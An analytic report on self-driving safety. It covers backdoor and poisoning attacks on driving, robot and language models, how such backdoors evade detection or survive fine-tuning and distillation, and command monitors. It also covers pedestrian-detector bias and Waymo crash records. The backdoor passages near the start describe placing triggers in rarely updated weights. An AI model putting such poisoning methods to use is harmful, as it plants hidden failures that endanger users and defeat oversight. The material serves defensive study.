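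A developer who suspects a backdoor can also try to reconstruct its trigger. A method called Neural Cleanse, from 2019, searches for a small pattern δ and a mask m that together turn any picture x into the answer y*:

min over m, δ of Σₓ L(θ, (1 − m) · x + m · δ, y*) + λ · |m|

The mask sets which pixels the pattern covers, and λ sets the penalty for covering more of them. The developer repeats the search for each answer the model can give. If one answer needs a much smaller pattern than the others, that pattern may be a planted trigger. The developer has to compare sizes because this is essentially the search for an adversarial patch, which can succeed on a clean model too.

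The method suits a trigger such as a sticker on a sign, but it would not find one that consists of two cars overtaking at the same moment, because no patch of pixels represents that manoeuvre. Searching can also take a lot of computing power. Georgia Tech (2026) describes VillainNet, a backdoor in a "supernet", a large network that contains many smaller ones for different speeds and accuracies. The researchers estimate that finding the backdoor would take 66 times more computing power and time, which they consider infeasible.

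In *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud Public Datasets*, Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026) found that data augmentation, which expands a dataset with altered or generated examples, strengthened the effect of poisoned data. Some developers had hoped it would dilute the poison, because a generator that reproduces the most common features might leave out the rare poisoned ones. The researchers deleted half the points from some of the training shapes in one class, kept the correct labels, and trained a generator on the result. They then trained a classifier on the generated shapes and compared it with one trained directly on the poisoned originals.

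With 40% of the class poisoned, the attack's success rate was 5.8% without the generator and 17.6% with it. The team defined this rate as the extra missed objects divided by all test objects, only half of which belonged to the poisoned class. The attack therefore made the classifier trained on generated shapes miss about an additional 35% of that class.

Despite the paper's title, the shapes came from ModelNet, a collection of computer-designed objects, not from lidar recordings of roads. The attack also made the classifier worse overall instead of planting a backdoor, so ordinary tests would reveal it. The result is a good reason not to rely on a generator to clean poisoned data, but it provides little evidence about simpler augmentation, such as flipping pictures, or about the simulators that carmakers use.

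### Removing a backdoor, or failing to

If a maker finds the poisoned examples, it can delete them and retrain the model from scratch. This is the most reliable remedy, but it takes a lot of computing and works only if the maker finds enough of them. Pruning needs less computing. The maker removes parts of the network that are inactive on clean data, then fine-tunes the model to repair any damage. This method relies on the backdoor occupying parts that normal driving does not use.

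Fine-tuning on clean data is sometimes enough to remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened theirs, but they did not test a commercial chatbot's full training sequence. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, tested models that control robot arms. After clean fine-tuning in simulation, two earlier backdoors succeeded only 7.8% and 31.7% of the time.

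The researchers' backdoor still succeeded 95.3% of the time after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes some parts of these models 100 to 1,000 times less than others, and the researchers put the backdoor in those parts. When they spread it through the whole model instead, its success rate fell to 42.2%. Resetting a fifth of the model's modules lowered the original backdoor's success rate only to 90.4%, and compressing the camera images or adding noise to them had little more effect.

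This attacker controlled the weights before the user downloaded them, so the result applies to poisoned pretrained models, not to a few bad clips in a fleet's data. An attack counted as successful if the arm failed its task, whether or not it moved as the attacker had chosen. A carmaker that heavily retrained every part of a downloaded model might do better than these users did, but it could not assume that a little fine-tuning had removed the poisoning.

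Distillation can block a fault in a different way, because the small student model starts with its own weights and can learn the fault only from the larger teacher's answers. In the lane example, if no picture in the distillation data contains the mud, nothing pushes the student's w towards 60. If muddy pictures appear, the teacher gives wrong answers for them and the student learns the fault. A common trigger is therefore more likely to pass to the student, though it is harder to plant.

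*Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) tested backdoor poisoning in language models during distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher. When the two models were the same size, 10 poisoned examples, or 1% of the data, had little effect after eight passes through the data, but after 16 passes through the same data the trigger worked about 67% of the time. When their sizes differed, the success rate stayed near zero at 1% poisoning but rose at higher poisoning rates. Waymo's students are smaller than their teachers, which resembles the safer case, but results from language models may not carry over to driving models.

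A monitor can check a model's actions without finding the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor inspected each command before the agent ran it. It caught every malicious command, but these were all the same command, and it raised false alarms on 1.73% of legitimate ones. The equivalent in a car is a check on the planned path, although a check that learned from the same poisoned data might approve a dangerous path.

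### The public record

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a poisoned driving model in cars on the road. TechTime's account of Upstream's automotive security report lists training-data poisoning as a risk, not as something that has happened to a carmaker. Upstream (2026) attributes 67% of its 494 incidents to telematics and cloud systems, which connect cars to their makers. Break-ins there could give an attacker access to fleet recordings, but evidence that data was stolen does not show that anyone altered it.

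Reports from outside the car industry also need careful reading. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* says that in May 2026 researchers found malware in the top-trending model repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. This shows that attackers can get a malicious download in front of many developers. But malware attacks the computer that opens the file, while a model with a backdoor may contain no malicious code. Vectra AI, which sells security products, also says that none of the surveys it checked gives a figure for how often poisoning occurs.

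The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist. A backdoor exists only in a model's weights, and outsiders cannot examine a carmaker's weights or training data. To confirm poisoning, an investigator would need access to both. They would also have to show that the fault disappears when the carmaker retrains the model without certain examples, and that somebody planted those examples on purpose.

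## Do pedestrian detectors miss some people more often than others?

A driving model can work worse for some people than for others even if nobody has tampered with its training data. Public pedestrian detectors miss children much more often than adults. The evidence on skin tone is weaker, and the gap in the best-known result shrank from 7.52 percentage points to 0.44 when the researchers revised their paper.

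### Counting a miss

Researchers test a detector on pictures in which somebody has already drawn a box around each person. A person counts as found if one of the detector's boxes matches the drawn box closely enough, by the measure

overlap = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside either box

The usual minimum overlap is 0.5. Suppose the box around an adult is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the left. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the overlap is 0.6 and the adult counts as found. With a child's box of 20 by 50 pixels, the same error gives an overlap of 500 ÷ 1,500, or 0.33, and the child counts as missed. Errors are probably smaller on smaller boxes, but some recorded misses may be people who were detected but boxed inaccurately.

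Most studies work out the miss rate, the share of people missed, for each group and subtract one group's rate from another's:

gap = miss rate for children − miss rate for adults

Researchers call the difference between two groups' miss rates the equal opportunity difference. *Bias behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the proportion of undetected children is "20.14% higher compared to adults". This is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. The detectors missed 23.75% of adults on average and 43.89% of children, so they missed children 1.85 times as often as adults.

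The team first published the work as *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023). The results for three of its detectors show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 6.92% | 28.26% | 21.34 points | 4.1 |
| YOLOX | 26.90% | 52.96% | 26.06 points | 2.0 |
| CSP | 37.74% | 50.42% | 12.68 points | 1.3 |

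YOLOX has the widest gap in percentage points, and Faster R-CNN has the highest ratio. CSP looks fairest by both measures, but it missed about half of the children, nearly twice as many as Faster R-CNN.

None of these figures includes false alarms, where a detector reports a person who isn't there. Researchers can't easily compare false alarms between groups because there is no real person whose age or skin tone they could record. A detector could get low miss rates for every group by reporting people all over the picture, but the car would then brake for no reason.

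### Eight detectors and 8,311 pictures

Li and colleagues tested eight public detectors, none of them from a carmaker. Four were general-purpose models that also find cars and traffic lights (YOLOX, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN), and four were built for pedestrians (ALFNet, CSP, MGAN and PRNet). The 8,311 pictures came from four sets: CityPersons, the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons, and BDD100K, a collection of American street scenes.

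The picture sets recorded where people were but mostly not their gender or age, so two annotators separately marked people as male or female and as child or adult. An arbitrator helped settle disagreements. The annotators left out anyone less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden, because they could not judge such people reliably. They produced 16,070 gender labels and 20,115 age labels, based on how people looked rather than their actual gender or age.

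Only 591 of the people with age labels were children. With so few, two annotators who called everybody an adult would agree every time without having looked. The team therefore measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was between 0.80 and 0.93 for every set of labels, so the annotators rarely disagreed.

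In the first version, every detector missed children more often than adults on every set of pictures, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and picture set. With 591 children, the margin of error on the children's average miss rate is about 4 points, so chance cannot explain a 20-point gap.

Overall, the detectors' miss rates for women and men differed by only 1.1 percentage points. By day, the detectors missed about 20% of both, but at night they missed 40.1% of women and 36.6% of men. The journal version still reports significant gender gaps at night.

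The age gap also seemed to grow at night, from 22 points to 27, but this is much less certain. The published rates imply that only 71 of the children appeared in night pictures, so the margin of error on their miss rate is about 11 points.

### How the skin-tone gap shrank

The first version, from August 2023, mentioned dark-skinned people in its title and reported that detectors missed them more often than light-skinned people, by 7.52 points. OECD's *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* lists 13 news articles on the finding from four days that month, including one headlined "Driverless Cars Can't Detect Dark-Skinned Pedestrians as Well as Others". IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children* warned readers that the study had not yet been peer-reviewed.

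By April 2024 the team had renamed the paper *Bias Behind the Wheel*, and its abstract stressed age. The later versions put the overall skin-tone gap at 0.44 points, and the journal version's abstract does not mention a skin-tone gap. The machine-written summary on the OECD's page still gives the original finding.

The number of pictures and labels stayed the same, so extra data cannot explain the change. The first version's results for each detector are a better clue to the cause.

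| Detector | Light-skinned people missed | Dark-skinned people missed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 8.08% | 38.78% | 30.7 |
| RetinaNet | 10.76% | 38.78% | 28.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 6.72% | 4.31% | −2.4 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.35% | 3.68% | −2.7 |
| ALFNet | 42.55% | 43.98% | 1.4 |
| CSP | 61.38% | 64.77% | 3.4 |
| MGAN | 52.94% | 54.88% | 1.9 |
| PRNet | 59.65% | 59.44% | −0.2 |

YOLOX and RetinaNet account for almost all of the average gap, which is 0.24 points without them. Both detectors missed exactly the same number of dark-skinned people, 306 out of 789, while the other two general-purpose detectors missed about 30 each. The identical counts could be a coincidence, or they could mean that something went wrong when the team ran or scored those two models.

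The average miss rates for adults and children also fell by about 3 points between the versions, so the team probably changed the detection results or the scoring as well as the emphasis. The journal version's abstract gives no reason. In a copy that still had the original title, the abstract reported the 7.52-point gap, but the conclusion already described "balanced detection performance" for light-skinned and dark-skinned people.

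A gap of 0.44 points doesn't prove that detectors work equally well for both groups, because with this many labels, the margin of error for a single detector that misses about 30% of people is about 3.6 points either way. The first version also found that the skin-tone gap widened in dim and low-contrast pictures, but the effect was strongest in YOLOX and RetinaNet, the two models whose results look doubtful.

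### The studies of 2019

The skin-tone labels came from Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*. They divided people in BDD100K into two groups using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists designed to predict how easily skin burns. Three online workers looked at each person in the training pictures, and the label counted if two of them agreed. The researchers first tried to label everyone, but even the same annotator labeled small pictures inconsistently, so they kept only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels.

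Their models consistently did better on light-skinned people, by 4% to 10% in average precision, a score that reflects both missed people and false alarms. The main test set, however, contained only 387 light-skinned people and 100 dark-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues gave the possible error in each group's score as

± √(ln(k/δ) ÷ n)

where k is the number of models, n is the number of people and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. For one model, 100 people and a δ of 5%, the error is 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is larger than any gap they found. They calculated that confirming a gap of 0.05 would take about 12,000 light-skinned and 4,000 dark-skinned people. They took some reassurance from seeing the same pattern across many models and in the training pictures, but those results are not independent evidence, because the models had already learned from the training pictures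 and all faced the same small test set.

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) compared 33 detection methods on 589 people in ordinary street photographs. Of these methods, 27 missed children more often than adults, including all of the best 24. The paper gives the average difference as "0.04 percentage points", but its rates run from 0 to 1, so this means 4 points. For the best 24 methods, the difference was 7 points, and the children's miss rate was about 1.4 times the adults'. Women had slightly higher miss rates than men, but the difference was not significant.

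The agreement among 24 methods is limited evidence because all were tested on the same children, of whom there were only about 41. A few awkward poses could have raised all the miss rates together. Brandão also labelled everyone himself, and the photographs were not taken from cars. Most of the methods are now obsolete, as *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) points out, and only two were deep networks. The larger study later found bias in the same direction using eight deep networks and 591 children, so the age result has held up much better than the early result on skin tone.

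Brandão also noticed that the most accurate method missed children almost twice as often as adults, but still detected more children than the next-best method. A carmaker that chose the next-best method for its smaller gap between children and adults would therefore have missed more children.

### Why a detector misses some people

The simplest cause is size. A person's height in a picture is

height in pixels = focal length × real height ÷ distance

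To a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult 1.75 metres tall is about 88 pixels high at 20 metres, and a child of 1.1 metres is 55. If a detector can only find people at least 50 pixels high, it can find the adult up to 35 metres away but the child only up to 22. Li and colleagues found that the bounding boxes around children and around undetected people both tended to be small. That fits the explanation that children are missed because they look smaller, although comparing children and adults of the same height in pixels would test it better. Children also run, crouch and bend down more than adults, so their outlines vary more.

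Parked cars partly hide many pedestrians, and detectors tend to miss people most often when the hidden part is the hips or legs. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors, including versions of the recent YOLOv12, on 194,909 people in pictures from 31 European cities. Hiding a hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 4.7 for a part of the head. A low obstacle that hides an adult's legs may hide most of a small child, so such obstacles could also widen the gap between children and adults.

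On average, the detectors also missed people with their legs together more often than people in mid-stride, by 6.8 percentage points, and people seen from the side more often than people seen from behind, by 6.3 points. Someone seen from the side is often crossing the road in front of the car. These gaps barely changed when the team counted only people taller than 110 pixels, so size in the image does not explain them.

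A person's outline is harder to see when it is about as bright as the background. At night, dark clothes can be almost as dark as the road, and exposed dark skin may add to the problem. A light-skinned face can be harder to see against a bright background.

Uneven data gives training less reason to correct mistakes on a small group. If 3% of the people in the training pictures are children, about the same share as in the larger study's test pictures, the model minimises something like

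0.97 × average error on adults + 0.03 × average error on children

A one-point improvement for adults then counts as much as a 32-point improvement for children. The model also trains on fewer examples of children's shapes and movements. Brandão suggests that school hours make the shortage worse, because children are indoors for much of the time when people take street pictures.

Missing labels can do more damage than missing pictures. If a training picture shows a wheelchair user but nobody has drawn a box around them, training treats any detection there as a false alarm, which teaches the model to ignore similar people. If labels are also missing from the test pictures, the test can't count the model's failures to detect the unlabeled people.

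### Wheelchairs, canes and unfamiliar streets

Most large driving datasets put all pedestrians in one category, according to *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026). An older dataset of more than 17,000 images labels people with mobility aids separately, but *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) notes that it shows only indoor settings such as hospitals.

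Liu and colleagues filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montréal car park and labelled more than 28,000 pictures. They trained seven detectors to tell nine categories apart. The detector with the best overall score, YOLOX, had a mean average precision of 0.72 for people in self-propelled wheelchairs, 0.44 for pedestrians without an aid and 0.09 for people with canes. No detector scored above 0.14 for people with canes.

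The low score for cane users came mostly from detectors labelling them as ordinary pedestrians rather than missing them, probably because a cane is so thin. A car would brake for either, so the label matters less for braking than for predicting how fast the person will walk.

The high score for wheelchair users probably overstates how well the detectors work. The volunteers were graduate students who did not normally use the aids, the camera stood on a 4-metre pole, and all the filming was done in one day. Some test pictures came from the same video as training pictures. A detector on a car would have to recognise unfamiliar chairs from a much lower viewpoint.

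Wheelchairs also vary a great deal. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) collected 467 pictures to test whether models could recognise different types, so that automated vehicles could accommodate their users. The models did well on clear pictures but worse on strongly blurred ones. Because the models only sorted wheelchairs into types, the study does not show how often detectors miss the people in them.

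With other sensors, gaps in detection between groups would have different causes. A thermal camera records heat instead of reflected light, so darkness and skin tone should matter less, though a person may be hard to pick out against warm tarmac. The 2025 thermal study is about detecting people with restricted mobility at traffic lights, where a fixed camera has an easier view than one on a moving car.

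Lidar doesn't need daylight either, but it records fewer points on smaller people. Beams 0.2 degrees apart are 14 centimetres apart at a distance of 40 metres, so about 12 rows of points land on an adult and 8 on a small child. In 2019, Brandão called for a study of bias in lidar data, but published comparisons of lidar miss rates by age or skin tone still seem to be rare.

The driving pictures in these studies came from Europe and the United States, so the miss rates may not apply to streets in Lagos or Delhi. Miss rates may differ even between Europe and America. In the first version of the eight-detector study, the four pedestrian-specific models missed 43% to 61% of light-skinned people in the American pictures, although these people were large and close to the camera. The general-purpose models missed 6% to 11%. Pedestrian-specific models are usually trained on pictures of European streets,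 which may partly explain the gap, but the two kinds of model also differ in design.

### Fixes and what they cost

Extra training on relevant pictures can narrow one gap and widen another. Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained the small version of YOLOv12, a general-purpose detector, further on CityPersons. The table shows the results for detections with a confidence score of at least 75%.

| Measure | Before | After |
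|---|---|---|
| All people missed | 62.0% | 56.8% |
| Gap, legs together against mid-stride | 12.6 points | 6.8 points |
| Gap, straight elbows against bent | 7.7 points | 4.3 points |
| Gap, side view against front view | 4.7 points | 7.2 points |
| Gap, side view against back view | 7.7 points | 11.5 points |

The team concludes that the extra training reduced bias for most attributes, and it did for legs and elbows. But the gaps grew for people seen from the side, who are the most likely to be crossing. At a confidence threshold of 25%, the extra training also raised the overall share of people the detector missed from 19.8% to 22.9%.

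Lowering the threshold helps more people at once. For the original detector, lowering it from 75% to 25% cut the overall miss rate from 62.0% to 19.8% and the gap between side and back views from 7.7 points to 3.7. The gap between standing and walking people fell only from 12.6 points to 11.4. A lower threshold also causes more false alarms, but the team did not report how many. A maker could lower the threshold only for small boxes, which would favour children, but distant poles and bins also produce small boxes.

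Engineers can rebalance training to make up for a shortage of examples. They can collect more pictures of a group, show the existing ones more often, or count mistakes on that group more heavily in the loss, as Wilson and colleagues proposed for skin tone. Where children make up 3% of the people, counting mistakes on them about 32 times as heavily would give both age groups equal influence. The model might then do slightly worse on adults, and it could memorise the few children in the data instead of learning what children look like in general. Balancing may also leave some of the gap in place. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), a study of face detection, cites earlier work in which dark-skinned people and women remained at a disadvantage however researchers balanced the data. Detecting pedestrians is a different task, but balancing would not remove poor contrast or small size from those pictures either.

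Simulated people could supply examples that are hard to film, and they avoid the privacy problems of photographing children. X-World, a simulated collection, already includes people with wheelchairs and canes. Liu and colleagues caution that simulations often lack the variety of real streets, so a maker would still need real pictures of these groups to check whether the training worked.

Choosing a better detector may be the easiest fix. In the 2025 posture tests, detectors with lower miss rates generally had smaller gaps, and Cascade R-CNN, which missed only 5.6% of people at the 25% threshold, had the smallest gaps overall. The journal version of the eight-detector study also found that detectors were both more accurate and fairer in some driving conditions. The age gap is harder to close. In the first version of that study, Cascade R-CNN still missed 30.8% of children, compared with 7.9%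 of adults.

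## Does a gap in detection become unequal harm on the road?

Detector studies score each picture separately, but a moving car takes many pictures of the same person. If the detector misses a child in one frame, it has another chance a fraction of a second later. The harm depends on how long the misses last and how much room the car has to avoid the child.

### From one missed frame to an impact

At 30 mph and 20 pictures a second, a car moves 0.67 metres between frames, and if it brakes at 6 m/s² it needs 15 metres to stop. If a child steps out 20 metres ahead, the detector can miss the child in seven frames in a row and the car will still stop in time, ignoring any other delay in the system. If the child steps out 15 metres ahead, there is no room to spare, and the car hits the child at

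impact speed = √(2 · a · s)

where a is the braking rate and s is the distance the car covers before the detector finds the child. One missed frame leads to an impact at about 6 mph, and five lead to one at about 14 mph.

Now suppose the detector misses people in group A in 40% of frames and people in group B in 20%. If the misses are independent, the chances of five in a row are

group A: 0.4⁵ ≈ 1.0%

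group B: 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03%

The absolute gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to about one, but the ratio grows from 2 to 32. Long runs of misses are rare for both groups, but if the car meets both equally often, 97% of these runs happen to group A.

But consecutive frames are seldom independent, as with the attacks on road signs. If one cause, such as a low wall, affects all five frames or none, the chances of a miss in all five stay at 40% and 20%.

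Even a few lasting causes greatly raise the chance of repeated misses. Suppose something hides 10% of group A and 5% of group B for all five frames, and the other misses are independent. The overall miss rates can still be 40% and 20%, but the chances of five misses in a row are now 10.4% and 5.0%, almost entirely because of the lasting causes. The main studies of children and skin tone tested separate pictures, so they do not show how long the misses would last, and nobody can convert their miss rates directly into crash risks.

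### What tracking and lidar change

A tracker can carry a person through a few missed frames, but only after it has added them to its list, which may take several detections. If it needs three in a row and the frames are independent, the average wait in frames is

(1 − p³) ÷ (p³ · (1 − p))

where p is the chance of detecting the person in each frame. The wait is 4.8 frames for group B (p = 0.8) and 9.1 for group A (p = 0.6). At 30 mph, the car travels almost 3 metres further before it registers someone from group A. That hardly matters when the person is 60 metres away in plain view. It can matter a great deal when a child runs out from between parked cars.

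Lidar can reduce the gap if the car accepts a detection from either the camera or lidar. Suppose the camera misses group A in 40% of frames and group B in 20%, while lidar independently misses each group in 5%. Both sensors then miss group A in 2% of frames and group B in 1%. The ratio is still 2, but the gap has fallen from 20 percentage points to one. If group A consists of children, who return fewer lidar points, lidar might miss them in 10% of frames. The combined rates would then be 4% and 1%, doubling the ratio. Adding lidar makes little difference if a parked van blocks the view of both sensors.

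### What Waymo's crash data show

Calculating crash rates requires mileage data, which only a few operators publish (Jang, 2026, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*). Waymo is one of them, and its latest data cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo counts the crashes it has to report to NHTSA, whoever was at fault, and compares them with an estimate of how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The estimate comes from police records for the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. About 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure to compensate.

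| Crashes with an injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| All types | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |

The pedestrian result does not depend on the correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the expected number would be about 63, and seven would still be 89% fewer.

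Many driverless cars crash with nobody inside to be hurt, which lowers their injury rate in comparisons that include occupants. In Jang's analysis of federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, which covered every operator, 28.1% of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 65.6% of human-driven ones. The figure for driverless cars with passengers was 43.8%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference. But an empty car can injure a pedestrian as badly as a full one, so this cannot explain Waymo's low pedestrian figure.

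Jang also cites a 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which Waymo lists as a research partner. The study found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years.

### Too few crashes to compare groups

Waymo's published comparison does not divide pedestrians by age, skin tone or disability, so a large overall improvement could hide a gap between groups. Suppose human drivers would have injured children in 20 crashes and adults in 73, and that three of Waymo's seven crashes injured children and four injured adults. Injury crashes would be 85% lower for children and 95% lower for adults with Waymo, but children's share of them would double, from 22% to 43%.

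Seven crashes are too few to detect such a gap reliably. If the cars met two groups equally often and both faced the same risk, a 6–1 split or a more uneven one would still occur by chance about one time in eight. Only a 7–0 split would pass the usual test of statistical significance, and it would occur only about 6% of the time if one group faced twice the risk of the other. Researchers would need about 70 pedestrian injury crashes for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk. At Waymo's current rate, that would take about 2.7 billion miles, and more for a small group such as wheelchair users.

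Serious injuries are even rarer. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than it would expect from human drivers, a reduction of 95%, which implies that its cars were in about three such crashes. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths alone.

The operators' written accounts of crashes might mention a pedestrian's age, but they are unreliable. According to Jang, of 241 crashes with a recorded injury, at least 18 had accounts that omitted the injury. It would be better to measure how far away the cars first detect children and adults, using the fleet's own recordings. The cars pass pedestrians constantly, so this would not require waiting for crashes.

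### Why the cars passed school buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off.

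Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17 and filed the recall report in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The problem arose because a change to prediction combined badly with an existing rule, not because the cars failed to detect children. The cars had responded to the bus, and Waymo says the sensors that detect pedestrians kept working as the cars drove past. The situation was also common, since school buses stop every school day. The danger still fell mainly on children, because they are the people who get on and off school buses. Comparing miss rates for children and adults would not have revealed this unequal risk, because it did not come from a gap in detection.

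Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry on November 9, 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents under investigation happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair, and NHTSA has yet to determine their causes.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal crash investigators, describes an incident in Austin on January 12. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The worker's wrong answer is not evidence of a biased model, although the account does not explain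 why the car requested this check. Another incident two days later involved a bus on a special-needs route, but the NTSB does not indicate that the car treated that bus differently.

### What happened in Santa Monica

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video, places the SUV in the January 2026 collision in a queue of traffic. NHTSA had first described it as double-parked. A 9-year-old girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign. She crossed quickly between that vehicle and the SUV in front of it, into the path of an empty Waymo car coming the other way. The Waymo car was doing 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 12 metres beyond the end of a 15 mph zone.

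According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and hit her at under 6 mph. Waymo estimates from its model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a 6 mph impact has less than a fifth of the energy of a 14 mph one.

But Waymo's comparison puts the human driver "in this same situation", apparently at the same speed, and a slightly slower approach might have avoided the collision. Over the same distance and with the same braking, a car could have stopped completely from

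√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 mph

At 15 mph, the limit that had applied 12 metres earlier, the car would probably have stopped just short of the girl, according to a rough estimate from Waymo's rounded speeds. This suggests that the car's speed deserves as much attention as its reaction time. NHTSA expects to examine whether the system keeps to posted limits near schools.

If Waymo's account is accurate, this collision is not evidence that its cars detect children late. Investigators could check this by replaying the recording with an adult-sized figure in the girl's place. A child running between queuing cars at drop-off time is foreseeable and not rare. It is still unclear whether the car handled the situation badly, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

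NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a related petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast near schools. The petition includes three links to videos and reports no crashes. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant it.

### Predictions based on typical adults

A car can detect everyone equally well and still predict some people's movements worse than others'. The simplest predictor assumes that a pedestrian will keep moving at the same speed in the same direction. Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp (2023) found in *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving* that this works well in most cases but misses some common behaviour.

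Children are especially likely to break the assumption that pedestrians will keep the same speed and direction. *Intrinsic group behaviour* (2017) found that walking speeds varied widely in pairs with a young member, and its videos showed children moving erratically. Suppose a child is walking along the kerb at 1 metre per second, then turns and runs into the road at 3 metres per second. One second later, a prediction based on constant speed and direction is wrong by about 3.2 metres. For an adult who speeds up from 1.4 to 1.6 metres per second without turning, the error is 0.2 metres.

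The same study found that elderly pairs walked more slowly. A model tuned to typical adult speeds could therefore predict that an older person will clear the road sooner than they actually will. A 10-metre crossing takes about 7 seconds at 1.4 metres per second and about 11 seconds at 0.9. A car that keeps updating its prediction should detect the slower pace, but it may already have started to move.

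Standard scores can hide these errors because they average the distance between predicted and actual positions over everyone. If the average error is 0.2 metres for adults and 0.6 metres for children, and 3% of the pedestrians are children, the overall score is 0.212 metres. A model that predicted children's positions as accurately as adults' would score 0.2 metres, and a developer would hardly notice the difference.

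*Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) changed the training loss to focus on safety. The average error fell by only about 10%, from 0.210 to 0.190 metres, but the number of predictions with an average error above 1 metre fell by 35%, from 247 to 161. Counting large errors separately for children, older people and people with mobility aids would show who benefits from such a change. Comparisons of prediction error by age seem scarce.

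### Who gets more room

A planner often has to divide limited space between road users. If it steers the car away from a cyclist on one side, the car gets closer to a pedestrian on the other. A planner that weighs each risk by the detector's confidence could turn a detection gap into unequal treatment.

Imagine a car passing between a child and an adult with 3 metres of clearance to divide between them. The planner chooses the child's share x to minimise

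c₁ ÷ x + c₂ ÷ (3 − x)

where c₁ and c₂ are the detector's confidence that the child and the adult are there. If both are 0.9, each person gets 1.5 metres. If the detector is only 0.5 confident about the child, the child gets 1.3 metres and the adult 1.7. The detector has found both people, so neither counts as a miss, but the car passes closer to the child. A rule that gives every detected person the same minimum clearance would limit this effect.

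Accurate estimates can also lead to an unfair result. A planner that minimises expected injury might pass closer to a cyclist with a helmet than to one without, because the helmet makes a serious injury less likely. The careful cyclist would then be more likely to be hit. Makers do not appear to publish how their planners weigh such risks, so outsiders cannot tell whether any commercial fleet does this.

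### Where the cars drive

Waymo says its mix of driving largely reflects where customers want to go. It also trains on recordings of that driving, which presumably contain more streets and pedestrians from busy districts than from places with few customers. The cars might then perform less well in unfamiliar neighbourhoods. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see the fleet's restriction to pre-mapped urban roads as a limitation of the safety data.

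Waymo's service area is also growing faster than the evidence about it. In October 2026, Waymo (2026) announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory in five metropolitan areas. Three of these, Nashville, Orlando and San Diego, are not among the five areas covered by its safety comparison.

Waymo's injury crash rate was 65% below the human benchmark in Los Angeles and 90% below it in San Francisco. Such differences are weak evidence that the software works better in one city than another, because they depend heavily on how often human drivers crash in each place. Across the existing cities, Waymo's rate ranged from 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark varied much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

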